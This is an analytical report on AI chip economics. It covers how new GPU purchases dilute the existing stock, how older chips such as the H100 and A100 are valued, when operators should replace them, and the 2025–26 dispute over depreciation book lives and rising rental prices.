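| 2024 | 120 | 1.09 | 23% |
| 2025 | 196 | 2.08 | 71% |

Spending grew by 63% in 2025, slightly less than assumed in the model. The latest year's share was still above 60% because price-performance almost doubled instead of rising by the assumed 49%. Dilution is much faster than average when a strong new generation arrives and slower in years without one.

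### Better chips and higher spending

If spending were constant and chips improved by 49% a year, the latest year's purchases would make up 33% of the stock. If chips never improved and spending grew by 70% a year, the share would be 41%. With both effects, it would be 60%, which is less than the sum of the two shares because the growth factors multiply.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so the dilution can be divided between its two causes. The natural logarithm is 0.40 for better chips (a factor of 1.49) and 0.53 for higher spending (a factor of 1.7), and these add up to 0.93, the logarithm of 2.53. By this measure, better chips account for about 43% of the dilution and higher spending for 57%.

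| Yearly improvement in price-performance | Latest year's share of the stock | Part of the dilution due to better chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0% |
| 32% (long-run trend across designs) | 55% | 34% |
| 36% (low end of the interval) | 57% | 37% |
| 49% (central estimate) | 61% | 43% |
| 66% (high end of the interval) | 65% | 49% |
| 100% (roughly the rate since mid-2024) | 71% | 57% |

All rows assume that spending grows by 70% a year. In most of them, spending causes more than half of the dilution, and that part would continue even if suppliers stopped releasing new chips.

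Data on the largest AI supercomputers suggest that better chips played a smaller role. Epoch AI found that the leading systems' computing performance grew 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025, while their hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore improved by only 25% a year, which accounts for about a quarter of the growth on the same logarithmic scale. But most Blackwell chips came into operation after that period. For the years since 2023, a figure of around 40% seems more realistic.

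### A leader and a newcomer

Suppose a leader spends $10 billion a year on chips for three years. A newcomer spends nothing in the first two years and $10 billion in the third. In the table, one unit of computing power is the amount that $10 billion bought in the first year.

| | No improvement | 49% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's stock | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1.49 + 2.22 = 4.71 | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 |
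| Newcomer's stock | 1 | 2.22 | 4 |
| Leader's advantage | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 1.75 to 1 |
| What the newcomer would have to spend in year three to draw level | $30 billion | $21 billion | $17.5 billion |

If chips did not improve, the newcomer would have to spend as much as the leader had in total to catch up. When they improve by 49% a year, it can catch up for about 30% less.

Chip improvement makes the absolute gap larger, however. At the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, one unit is about 385,000 H100s. At the end of the third year, the leader is ahead by about 960,000 H100-equivalents with 49% improvement, compared with 770,000 without it, because its second-year purchases are more powerful. Its relative advantage is smaller only because both companies' new chips are so powerful.

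How much a newcomer gains by waiting also depends on when it enters. With the actual average price-performance of 2023, 2024 and 2025, the leader's advantage would be 1.95 to 1. A newcomer that entered in 2024, against a leader with one earlier year of purchases, would have gained much less from waiting. The leader's advantage would have been 1.8 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 if chips had not improved.

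Chip turnover makes current spending matter more relative to past spending, which helps a newcomer only if it can match what the leader spends now. If the newcomer can afford only $5 billion in the third year, the leader's advantage at 49% annual improvement is 4.2 to 1. If the leader's budget grows by 70% a year, to $28.9 billion in the third year, and the newcomer matches that amount, the leader's advantage is only 1.55 to 1. But the newcomer then has to find almost three times as much money in its first year of buying as it would if the leader's budget had stayed flat.

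The leader also has to keep spending. If it skips the third year, it has spent $20 billion to the newcomer's $10 billion but has only 12% more computing power, and it falls behind if price-performance doubles every year. If both companies keep spending $10 billion a year, the leader has 2.1 times the newcomer's computing power in the third year, 1.45 times in the fourth and 1.24 times in the fifth.

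### Limits of the model

The model assumes that companies never retire chips. This makes little difference to the totals, because old chips contribute so little computing power. If a company scrapped every chip bought before the latest three years, it would lose about 6% of its computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also makes no explicit allowance for retirements, because the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted for ever. In the model, the last two years of purchases make up 84% of the stock.

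There is also a delay between buying chips and using them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took weeks. Because of this delay, the newest chips make up less of the usable stock than in the model.

Servers, networking and buildings cost money too. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, one estimate is that a complete server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the chips alone, and the premium for Blackwell racks is broadly similar. These extra costs reduce the computing power a given budget buys, but they don't much change how fast that computing power grows each year if they stay in proportion to chip spending. The same is probably true of power supply and cooling, because watts per dollar of chips have stayed roughly constant. But a leader may be able to put new chips in buildings it already has, while a newcomer has to pay for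 buildings too.

The model also counts only peak speed. Recent purchases may at first fall short of their peak speed while their software is immature. For agentic inference, however, they matter more than they do in the model. In mid-2026, chips less than a year old provided 78% of the world's capacity for agentic inference, compared with 62% of its capacity measured by peak speed.

Buyers also pay very different prices, and the difference can matter more than a year or two of progress. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e has 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, an Nvidia customer would need more than two years to close that gap. The comparison overstates Google's advantage, because Google's figure is based on what it pays its manufacturing partner, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Prices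 vary even for the same product. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each GB300 rack, while analysts at the bank HSBC put the usual price at $3 million. If a newcomer pays 25% more than the leader for its chips, the leader's advantage in the example rises from 2.1:1 to about 2.7:1.

Finally, the model describes companies that buy their chips. A developer that rents has only the computing power its current contracts cover, so its spending in earlier years adds to that power only if it secured a contract that is still running.

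## What determines the value of an older chip

An older chip's value depends on its future earnings and running costs, so it can still be worth a great deal to its owner even as its share of the world's computing power shrinks.

### The valuation formula

A chip is worth the sum of its future yearly profits, with later years counting for less:

value = Σ (Rₜ − Eₜ − Mₜ − Fₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, for t = 1 to T

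| Term | Meaning | Example: an H100 with four years left |
|---|---|---|
| Rₜ | Rental income in year t (hourly rate × hours rented) | $20,600 in the first year |
| Eₜ | Electricity for the chip and its cooling | $1,300 |
| Mₜ | Repairs | $800 |
| Fₜ | Space: the cost of the hall, or what the space could earn in its best other use | $1,500 |
| r | Discount rate: the yearly return the owner could get elsewhere at similar risk | 10% |
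| T | Years until the chip fails or no longer covers its costs | 4 |

If a company uses the chip itself, R is the rent it would otherwise pay for the same computing power. Any scrap value would add a little to the chip's worth.

The first-year income is what the H100 would earn if it were rented around the clock at $2.35 an hour, the rate for one-year contracts in March 2026 according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The electricity cost is based on 1,453 watts per installed H100 and an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The figures for cooling, which adds at least 30% to the chip's own consumption, and for repairs, at 3% of the purchase price a year, come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025). The cost of space is based on a building cost of $14 million to $16 million per megawatt, spread over 15 years. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives that building cost for IREN,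 a neocloud. The discount rate is slightly above the 6% to 9.5% that IREN pays on its GPU loans.

An H100 costs about $3,600 a year to run, or 41 cents an hour. If its rent stays at $2.35 an hour for four years, the chip is worth about $54,000. If the rent falls by 30% a year, it is worth about $32,000. These values assume the chip is installed and has a customer, and they include its share of the server.

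The formula does not include the price the owner paid for the chip. A company that bought an H100 for $30,000 in 2023 and one that paid $26,000 in 2025 own equally valuable chips if the chips have the same remaining life. Accounting choices don't affect the value either. Spreading $26,000 over three years gives a cost of 99 cents an hour, and spreading it over six gives 49 cents, but customers pay the same rent in both cases. The purchase price matters only when a company is deciding whether to buy the chip.

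### When new chips are plentiful

Rent is the most uncertain term, and how it changes when a new generation arrives depends on the supply of new chips. If anyone can buy as many as they want, operators add chips until the rent just covers the cost of owning and running one. Suppose a new chip costs c dollars an hour to own and run and does q times as much work as an old one. The work an old chip does in an hour then costs c/q dollars on the new chip, so customers have no reason to pay more than that for an hour on the old one.

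When a better chip arrives, the value of an old chip falls by a larger percentage than its rent, because its running costs stay the same. Suppose an old chip rents for $3 an hour, and a new one does six times the work and costs $6 an hour to own and run. The new chip can do the old chip's work for $1 an hour, so the old chip's rent falls towards $1. If the rent reaches $1 and running costs are 41 cents an hour, the owner's hourly profit falls from $2.59 to 59 cents. That is a drop of 77%, compared with 67% for the rent.

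How far an older chip's rent falls also depends on the work, because Rubin's lead over Blackwell grows with response speed. By Ibarra and colleagues' figures, an ample supply of Rubins would cut a Blackwell GB200's rent from $1.84 an hour, its cost of ownership, to about $1.23 for ordinary work, or to $0.61 if customers wanted only very fast answers.

However, an older chip is worth running as long as its rent covers electricity and repairs, which cost only about 24 cents an hour for an H100. If an H100 had rented for $3 an hour, a new chip would have to provide about twelve times as much computing per dollar to push the H100's rent below that level.

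Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, argues that resale prices could fall especially far in a glut because the sellers and potential buyers are largely the same companies. Nvidia's customers would all be replacing chips at about the same time, and few other companies have the power, cooling, networking and expertise to run used ones.

Prices for the A100 fit this argument. According to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a used 40-gigabyte A100 cost $1,900 in March 2026. A few months earlier, A100s rented for about $1.35 an hour, enough to bring in $1,900 in two months. The rented chips may have had a different amount of memory, but that can hardly explain such a large gap between price and rental income. Much of the value evidently lies in having the chip installed, powered and connected.

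Princeton CITP also makes the doubtful claim that rents had fallen to operating costs plus a small margin by December 2025. H100s then rented for $2.10 an hour, about five times the running costs in the example. IREN's cloud business reported a gross margin of 86% before depreciation in the third quarter of 2026, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, so direct operating costs were only 14% of its revenue. Rents were higher by then, but not by enough for $2.10 to have been a break-even price.

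### When computing power is scarce

If suppliers cannot make enough new chips, or owners have nowhere to install them, the cost of a new chip no longer limits the rent. Owners can rent out every working chip, and rents rise until some buyers drop out. The remaining buyer willing to pay the least sets the price for everyone.

Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power, and customers want exactly 100 at $2 per unit. A year later, new chips have doubled the supply to 200 units, but customers now want 300 at $2. The price rises, perhaps to $3, until demand falls to 200. At that price, an older chip that provides one unit earns 50% more than it did a year earlier, even though better chips are now available.

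In the winter of 2025–26, the H100's one-year rental rate rose by almost 40% in five months, while Blackwell systems were shipping in volume. SemiAnalysis reports that most observers had expected Blackwell to push Hopper rents down considerably. It argues that rents could rise much further, because AI tools may be worth five to ten times what they cost to use. SemiAnalysis also arranges GPU rentals and sells price data, so it has an interest in an active market, but other companies' figures support the price increase well.

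Comparing the newest chips' rental price with their cost helps show whether supply is scarce. From October 2026, the neocloud Nebius charged $9.50 an hour for a B300 without a long contract, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a GB300, which uses the same chip, costs its operator $2.36 an hour. Prices without a commitment always include a premium for flexibility, but a fourfold difference would not last if competitors could freely add chips.

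Older chips can cost more than newer ones for the same computing speed. Nebius charged $4.50 for an H100 and $3.80 for the equivalent peak 8-bit speed on a B300, which is about 2.5 times as fast by that measure. Some customers choose Hopper chips such as the H100 because their software already runs well on them, and others take what is available. SemiAnalysis adds that H100s can still be the cheapest option for some training work.

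Higher prices for new chips also support the value of old ones, even without a shortage. They raise c in the ample-supply calculation, which raises the rent an owner can charge for an old chip and still compete. In early 2026, a steep rise in memory prices led manufacturers to charge much more for servers, and some operators postponed or abandoned their projects.

An owner has to guess how long scarcity will last. The H100 in the example would be worth about $10,500 if its rent fell by two-thirds immediately, and about $34,000 if that drop came after two years. Each of the two years of scarcity adds between $11,000 and $12,500, which is more than the chip's entire value in a well-supplied market.

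Rents may also fall before new chips arrive. In late 2026, SpaceX reportedly cut its rates for smaller Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35%. SemiAnalysis, cited in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, says SpaceX plans to install newer chips the following year, so it needs to fill its existing capacity quickly.

### When electricity is the limit

So far, an old chip has competed with new ones only for customers. On a site with a fixed power supply, it also competes with them for electricity. An owner with spare power can install new chips and keep the old ones running. An owner without it has to remove old chips to make room, and should do so if

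new chips' income per megawatt − their yearly capital cost per megawatt > old chips' income per megawatt

The electricity bill is roughly the same whether the owner keeps the old chips or replaces them, so it doesn't affect the decision. Selling the old chips would make replacement slightly more attractive.

The table applies the rule to H100s and GB300s at Nebius' rents. The GB300's power use is based on SemiAnalysis' figure of about 24,000 chips in a 50-megawatt cluster.

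| | H100 (keep) | GB300 (replace) |
|---|---|---|
| Power per installed chip | 1,453 watts | 2,083 watts |
| Chips per megawatt | 688 | 480 |
| Rent per chip-hour | $4.50 | $9.50 |
| Income per megawatt per year | $27.1 million | $39.9 million |
| Purchase cost per megawatt | Already spent | $29.0 million |
| Yearly capital cost (five years at 9% interest) | – | $7.5 million |
| Income less capital cost | $27.1 million | $32.5 million |

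Replacing the H100s would bring in an extra $5.4 million per megawatt per year. The purchase cost is what IREN paid for the servers it installed for Microsoft, which Cape Fear Advisors calculated from IREN's filings. It is close to the $26.7 million implied by a price of about $4 million per GB300 rack in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. The income figure is realistic for short contracts, since CoreWeave and IREN have both reported signing some at around $40 million per megawatt.

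But the result is sensitive to rents. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* cites a SemiAnalysis finding that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% in November 2026. If Nebius' GB300 income fell by that much while H100 rents stayed the same, about three-quarters of the gain would disappear. Even at constant rents, replacement pays only if the GB300s earn this income for at least two years and eight months.

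The advantage of GB300s over H100s is even smaller on longer contracts. IREN signed a five-year contract in late 2026 at $22 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, GB300s would bring in $14.5 million after capital costs. H100s bring in $14.2 million at the March rate of $2.35 an hour, and rents have risen since then. An owner choosing between those contracts would do about as well, and probably better, by keeping the H100s.

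Owners compare income when deciding which chips to remove, and at Nebius' rents, GB300s earn only about 1.5 times as much per megawatt as H100s. Princeton CITP therefore goes too far in predicting that H100s on power-limited sites will become untenable "at any rental price" once Blackwell is widespread. It bases this prediction on an index that rates Blackwell as about 25 times more efficient.

Rubin is a more expensive replacement. Morgan Stanley puts the price of a rack at about $7.8 million, and Nvidia plans for about 400 Rubins per megawatt. With the same interest rate and five-year life, the capital cost comes to $11.1 million per megawatt per year. A Rubin would have to rent for about $10.90 an hour to justify replacing H100s that earn $4.50, and for about $14.60 to justify replacing GB300s that earn $9.50. A rent of $14.60 is 54% more than the GB300 earns, but a Rubin has about twice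 the output at ordinary speeds, so replacing even fairly new chips could be profitable if customers were willing to pay in full for the extra output.

A chip that is not worth keeping on one site can still be valuable on another. On a full site, the H100's cost of space (F in the formula) is the $32.5 million per megawatt that GB300s would earn there, or about $47,000 per H100 per year. The H100 earns less than that, about $39,000. In a hall with spare power, F is close to zero, so moving the chip there could be better than scrapping it.

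### Halls that cannot take new racks

The replacement rule applies only if the new chips fit into the old building, and often they do not. Many older data halls use air cooling and can supply about 20 kilowatts per rack. A server with eight A100s draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, so three of them fit in one rack. A GB200 or GB300 rack draws 120 to 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* explains that owners would have to rebuild the power supply and the cooling before installing such racks.

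A rebuild adds to the cost of replacement, but the lost income matters more. If the rebuild cost as much as IREN's new buildings, about $15 million per megawatt, spreading the cost over 15 years at 9% interest would add $1.9 million a year. This would reduce the annual gain in the example from $5.4 million to $3.5 million. IREN needed about 14 months to go from groundwork to a working GB300 cluster at one of its sites. If the H100s stood idle for that long, the owner would lose about $32 million per megawatt and need nine years of the reduced gain to recover it. With half the delay, recovery would still take more than four years. Older chips in such halls can therefore stay in use long after better ones arrive.

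CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's release. The company had 1.5 gigawatts in operation in August 2026 and contracts for 4.2 gigawatts, so it had good reason to keep every working data hall in use.

This protection is incomplete, because manufacturers also sell Blackwell chips in servers of eight. Some of these servers use air cooling and draw less than 20 kilowatts, so an owner could put one in each rack. Eight-chip servers lack the links between 72 chips that make the large racks efficient for big models, but they can replace A100s and H100s in many other uses.

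Blackwell racks will probably be easier to replace than A100s were. Rubin reuses the Blackwell rack design, and Nvidia promises a "seamless transition". A hall with liquid cooling for GB200s should be much easier to convert to Rubin than an air-cooled hall, although the same power supply will run fewer Rubin chips. Operators may therefore replace GB200s earlier in their lives than they did A100s, even if GB200s are just as durable.

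### Wear and obsolescence

An old chip can lose value because it physically fails or because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Public debate often mixes the two. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, puts a chip's useful life at one to three years and attributes this to both causes. His evidence for physical wear is a statement by an unnamed Google architect that heat and electrical stress limit GPUs in use 60% to 70% of the time to a life of one or two years, and three at most.

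Failure data from large training runs do not support such a short life. In its report on Llama 3, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 H100s and attributed about 59% of them to the GPUs. That equals about 1.5% of the chips in 54 days, or 10% a year. Many of these faults did not destroy the chip, but even if all had, nearly three-quarters of the chips would still be working after three years at that rate.

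Records from older machines also point to longer lives. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that GPUs in the French supercomputer Jean Zay are busy 85% to 94% of the time for five or six years, which is heavier use than the architect described, and then run less intensively for several more. According to Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation*, Microsoft's Azure cloud retired its K80, P100 and P40 GPUs seven to nine years after their release and its V100s after about seven and a half.

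Azure's dates are weaker evidence because they do not show how many chips failed or when Microsoft bought them. Ornn also promotes financial products for managing the risk of falling GPU values. The chips with such long records are all older designs. Newer ones draw much more power, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) warns that extreme heat could raise failure rates. A maximum of three years looks far too low for Ampere and Hopper, but nobody yet knows how many GB300s will still work after six years.

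A new chip could fail early and still be a good investment. IREN expects its recent contracts to pay back the cost of the GPUs in about 18 months. At that rate, a chip that broke after three years would have earned twice its price, before running costs and interest.

Obsolescence is usually a larger risk to an older chip's value than hardware failure. In the example with falling rents, the 30% yearly decline reduced the average value of an H100 by 41%, from $54,000 to about $32,000. If 10% of H100s also failed permanently each year, that value would drop by another 17%, to about $26,000. Obsolescence can remove almost all of a chip's value while it still works. The 16-gigabyte version of Nvidia's V100 sold second-hand for $60 in March 2026, 99.4% below its launch price, yet *DumpsterCluster* used such cards to run a language model with 70 billion parameters.

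## What happened to the prices of older chips in 2025 and 2026

The rent for an H100 fell from more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 to about $2 in late 2025. Critics concluded that AI chips lose value much faster than their owners assume and that the largest technology companies were overstating their profits. In 2026, however, rents for older chips rose.

### The accusation of November 2025

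A company spreads the price of a server over the server's book life rather than counting it all as an expense in the year of purchase. It usually expenses an equal amount each year, a method accountants call straight-line depreciation. A longer book life means a smaller expense each year and a higher reported profit.

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 American housing collapse, accused the hyperscalers of stretching book lives to inflate their profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. By 2028, this would overstate profits by 20.8% at Meta and 26.9% at Oracle, according to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*. He argued that companies buying more of Nvidia's products should not be lengthening book lives to five or six years, because those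 products have cycles of two to three years.

The choice of book life changes the profit on a chip. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) estimates the income from an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, a price that includes its share of the server, network and storage. In the estimate, customers rent the chip 70% of the time, at actual market rates for the first three years and at $2.35 an hour after that. The last column applies a three-year book life to the same income.

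| Year | Income after running costs | Profit with a six-year book life | Profit with a three-year book life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $25,800 | $19,200 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $11,100 | $4,500 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $8,000 | $1,400 |
| 4, 5 and 6 (each) | $12,000 | $5,300 | $12,000 |

The total profit is about $61,000 either way. The six-year book life moves $20,000 of it from the last three years to the first three. A fast-growing company has many more new chips than old ones, so the longer book life raises its overall reported profit while that growth continues.

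Burry's argument has a gap because a chip's useful life can be longer than Nvidia's product cycle. Nvidia can release a new chip every year without reducing what older ones earn, provided customers still want them, so Burry also needs to explain why customers would stop wanting them.

Nvidia had answered doubts about chip lifespans by pointing to the second-hand market. In this "value cascade", chips move from frontier training to inference and then to general scientific computing. At Princeton CITP in December 2025, Mihir Kshirsagar accepted the logic but argued that it could justify depreciating chips over five or six years only under three conditions.

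The market would need enough buyers for the retired chips. Nvidia's data-centre sales exceeded $115 billion a year, but the market of businesses that might buy used chips was much smaller, and most companies rent their inference rather than buy chips. Buyers would also have to absorb each wave of old chips before the next arrived 12 to 18 months later. Kshirsagar compared this with Tesla, whose used cars lost 25% to 30% of their value a year after it cut the prices of new ones. Finally, demand would have to be strong, but H100 rents had fallen by 70% from their peak.

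The second condition is the most serious problem for owners. Prices of old chips would collapse if new supply grew faster than demand for AI, even if that demand kept growing and the old chips worked perfectly.

### The replies at the time

Defenders of the longer book lives mostly pointed out that older chips were still in use. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports that the research firm Alpine Macro argued that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. The firm also expected inference to grow faster than training, and argued that operators can often run inference on a larger number of old chips instead of the latest ones. Google was still running seven- or eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. Alpine Macro added that Chinese buyers would take almost any AI chip they could get.

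Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said its oldest A100s were still fully used. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said the company had rented out a batch of H100s again at 95% of the original price as soon as their contract expired, according to Tom's Hardware.

CoreWeave's example is the best evidence of these because it involves a price, though it covers only a single batch. Full utilization is weak evidence of value, since an owner will keep a chip busy even if the rent barely covers electricity. The software argument is also weaker than it looks, because if the same software speeds up new chips too, old ones produce more but are no more competitive.

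The defenders had a stronger case on physical wear. Zeoli cites replacement records from Delta, a supercomputer at the American research centre NCSA. Its operators replaced six cards, equal to 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s per year. Both rates are far below the roughly 10% a year implied by the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run. The H100 record covers only 146 days, so it is weak evidence of wear in later years.

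SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) took a middle position. It predicted that chips would spend about two years on training, two on real-time inference and two on less urgent work, but that companies would depreciate them over five years instead of six because Nvidia was releasing new chips faster.

### Book lives in company accounts

The table shows the number of years over which companies depreciate their servers. SiliconANGLE gives the November 2025 figures for Microsoft, Alphabet, CoreWeave and the neocloud Lambda.

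| Company | Book life of servers | Latest known change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five years for some, six for others | Cut from six to five for some equipment in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Lengthened in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Six years | None for servers in 2026 |
| Alphabet | Six years | Six years since 2023 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | – |
| Lambda | Five years | – |
| Nebius | Five years | Lengthened from four at the start of 2026 |

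The entry for Nebius' change is less certain than the others because its source, *NBIS earnings review Q4 FY25* (2026), is an automatically generated investment note. In October 2026, Microsoft raised the book life of its data-centre and office buildings from 15 years to 25, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. This does not affect its chips, which it replaces several times during a building's life.

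The company's annual report for 2025 shows that the longer book life reduced Meta's depreciation by $2.92 billion that year and increased its net income by $2.59 billion, or about $1 per share (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). The increase was about 4% of Meta's net income, which Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* puts at $60.5 billion.

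An extra year of book life matters much more to a neocloud, which owns little besides chips. Nebius (2026) reported depreciation of $212 million and an operating loss of $128 million for the first quarter of 2026. A server's annual depreciation is a quarter higher over four years than over five. If that applied to all of Nebius' depreciation, the charge would have been $265 million and the loss $181 million, about 40% larger. This is a rough estimate, because some of the depreciation is for other equipment and the change affects servers of different ages differently. Cash flow would have been the same.

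Amazon and Meta made opposite decisions in the same month, and some critics took this as proof that companies choose useful lives to suit their profits. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, disagrees. Accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so companies with different replacement plans can reasonably use different numbers. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should also subtract the expected resale price from their cost before it calculates depreciation, which brings its annual depreciation closer to that of a company that keeps its servers longer.

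Cooper adds that a company that overestimates how long its equipment will last eventually has to record the remaining value as an expense when it retires the equipment early. Amazon recorded about $920 million of such charges and related costs when it shortened its estimates. Amazon's decision is also credible because it lowered the company's reported profit.

Even an accurate six-year estimate of a chip's life can make profits look better than they are. A chip earns most in its first years, as the H100 example shows, but straight-line depreciation spreads its cost evenly over its life. Zeoli estimates that depreciation takes 29% of a company's income from its chips, after running costs, when its stock of chips grows by 75% a year, and 40% when the stock stops growing. About ten percentage points of profit margin would therefore disappear when growth ended, even if every chip lasted six years.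 So Burry may be right that current profits are overstated, even if he is wrong about how long chips last.

### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

Rents had already stopped falling when Burry made his accusation. The figures below come from Zeoli, Princeton CITP, *Какая амортизация GPU?*, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Rises Overnight After Strong Week* and Nebius' price list. The company Silicon Data tracks GPU prices, and a spot price is the current rate for immediate use.

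| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | More than $8 | Market rate |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data |
| January 2026 | Just under $2 | Silicon Data |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| August 2026 | Close to $3 | Silicon Data |
| Mid-September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |
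| September 2026 | $3.28 | Unsourced figure in a post on X |
| October 2026 | $4.50 | Nebius, without a long contract |

Only prices of the same type are directly comparable. Silicon Data's figure rose by roughly half between January and August, which fits the winter's rise in one-year contract rates. These increases are too large and consistent to be a measurement artifact. But the spot price in September 2026 was still about a quarter lower than in early 2025, and about a third of the 2023 peak.

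Despite the recovery, the market rate for renting an H100 did not rise above what it was when the chip was new. Elon Musk said in late 2026 that even H100s were renting for more than when they were new, according to Multiplayer.it. His claim may still be true of some long contracts, which were often much cheaper than the peak rate.

Mark Zuckerberg made a more modest claim in an interview on 12 October 2026. He said Meta would probably keep using its GPUs after their book lives ended, because computing power was scarce and even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. The rental data support this, though rents had been almost exactly at their low point a year earlier. The valuation formula for older chips, assuming the rent stays constant for the rest of the chip's life, gives about $43,000 for an H100 with five years left at $1.70 an hour. A year later, with four years left,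 the higher rent of $2.35 an hour raises the value to about $54,000.

Newer chips also became more expensive to rent. Rent for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, according to Silicon Data, a smaller percentage increase than the H100's. Kress said on Nvidia's November call that rents for the B300 had risen by more than 60% since its introduction, Observer reports.

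### Renewals, the A100 and resale prices

Contract renewals are better evidence than advertised prices because they show what customers agreed to pay. Kress also said that customers renewing multiyear Hopper rentals had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Double was the maximum, and she did not give an average. Still, customers would probably not have accepted an increase that large if they could easily have switched to something better.

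Patel explains in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* how renewals pushed up prices. Most of OpenAI's contracts run for five years, but many other customers signed H100 contracts lasting six months to three years. When those contracts expired, the chips went to whoever would pay the most, and Anthropic in particular needed capacity quickly. Nebius told investors in February 2026 that it had sold out for three quarters in a row and that prices for earlier generations of chips had not fallen.

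However, only a small part of the world's older chips has gone through this test. CoreWeave's chief financial officer said in August 2026 that capacity due for renewal was a very limited share of its fleet. When so few chips are available, a few urgent buyers can set a high price, but they might not be able to buy many more chips at that price.

CoreWeave's A100 contract, which runs into 2029, is the clearest example of an older chip having a long working life. The contract ends after the six-year period over which CoreWeave depreciates any A100 it bought before 2023. But the chips may be newer than the A100's 2020 release date suggests, and CoreWeave has not said what the customer will pay.

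Other data suggest that old A100s earn a modest but useful income. Amazon's cloud business charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and Zeoli found rents of $1.02 to $1.58 in September 2026, a decline of about 18% a year. Running the chip costs about 40 cents an hour, so it still rents for two and a half to four times its running costs.

Resale prices point in the same direction, but the figures need careful interpretation. According to Multiplayer.it, Silicon Data valued used B200s at 158% of their original price in October 2026, and found that A100s and H100s were worth much more than straight-line depreciation over three or five years would imply. Any resale price would meet that description for an A100 bought in 2020, because both schedules reduce its value to zero by 2025. The comparison is more informative for an H100 bought in late 2023, which would still have about 40% of its value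 after three years on the five-year schedule.

The B200's premium reflects the shortage more than the durability of chips. Buyers will pay more for a used chip than it cost new only if they cannot get a new one soon enough at the old price. The premium could disappear quickly if supply improves, even if the chips last for many years.

### Who benefits from high values

Most of the people who describe old chips as valuable own them, rent them out or sell new ones. Nvidia has the most at stake. At a conference in Berlin in October 2026, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that the cycle people had thought lasted four years probably lasted eight or more. If buyers expect to use a chip for eight years instead of four, they can justify a higher price, and lenders will accept the chip as security for a longer loan.

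Nvidia also has a direct financial interest in chip rents. Under some agreements with neoclouds, it receives a share of their income from renting out its equipment. It has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including up to $105 billion tied to a campus in Ohio where OpenAI plans to lease space. The guarantees therefore mainly cover leases, not the resale value of chips. But a collapse in chip rents would make it harder for tenants to pay, and Nvidia would then owe more. It had made no payments on its guarantees by 25 October 2026.

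An eight-year life is plausible for some chips. Google ran TPUs for that long, and cloud companies kept older Nvidia GPUs in service for seven to nine years. But those companies bought far fewer GPUs then, so they had much less to gain by replacing them. A chip can also stay in service while earning much less. If the rent for an H100 fell by 18% a year from today's $2.75 an hour, it would be about $1.24 after four years, and the owner would have to decide whether a new chip would earn more using the same space and power.

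CoreWeave and Nebius need high rents to repay their loans, and SpaceX rents out two of its data centres. Meta benefits less directly, since it uses most of its chips itself and is still buying new ones at the higher prices. Zuckerberg was arguing that owning data centres gives Meta an advantage over companies that rent, so he also had a reason to stress the H100's value.

These interests are a reason to give less weight to predictions, such as Huang's figure of eight years. They matter less for actual transactions, because customers who renew a Hopper contract at twice the old rate lose money if the chips are not worth that price.

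### What a glut would look like

H100 rents fell by more than half from mid-2023 to early 2025 while demand for AI was growing, so the critics were right that prices can fall quickly. But they wrongly assumed that rents would keep falling because the chips were getting older. The 2026 shortage raised rents for chips that were by then three years old, and Kshirsagar's test of the rental market now gives the opposite result from the one he reported.

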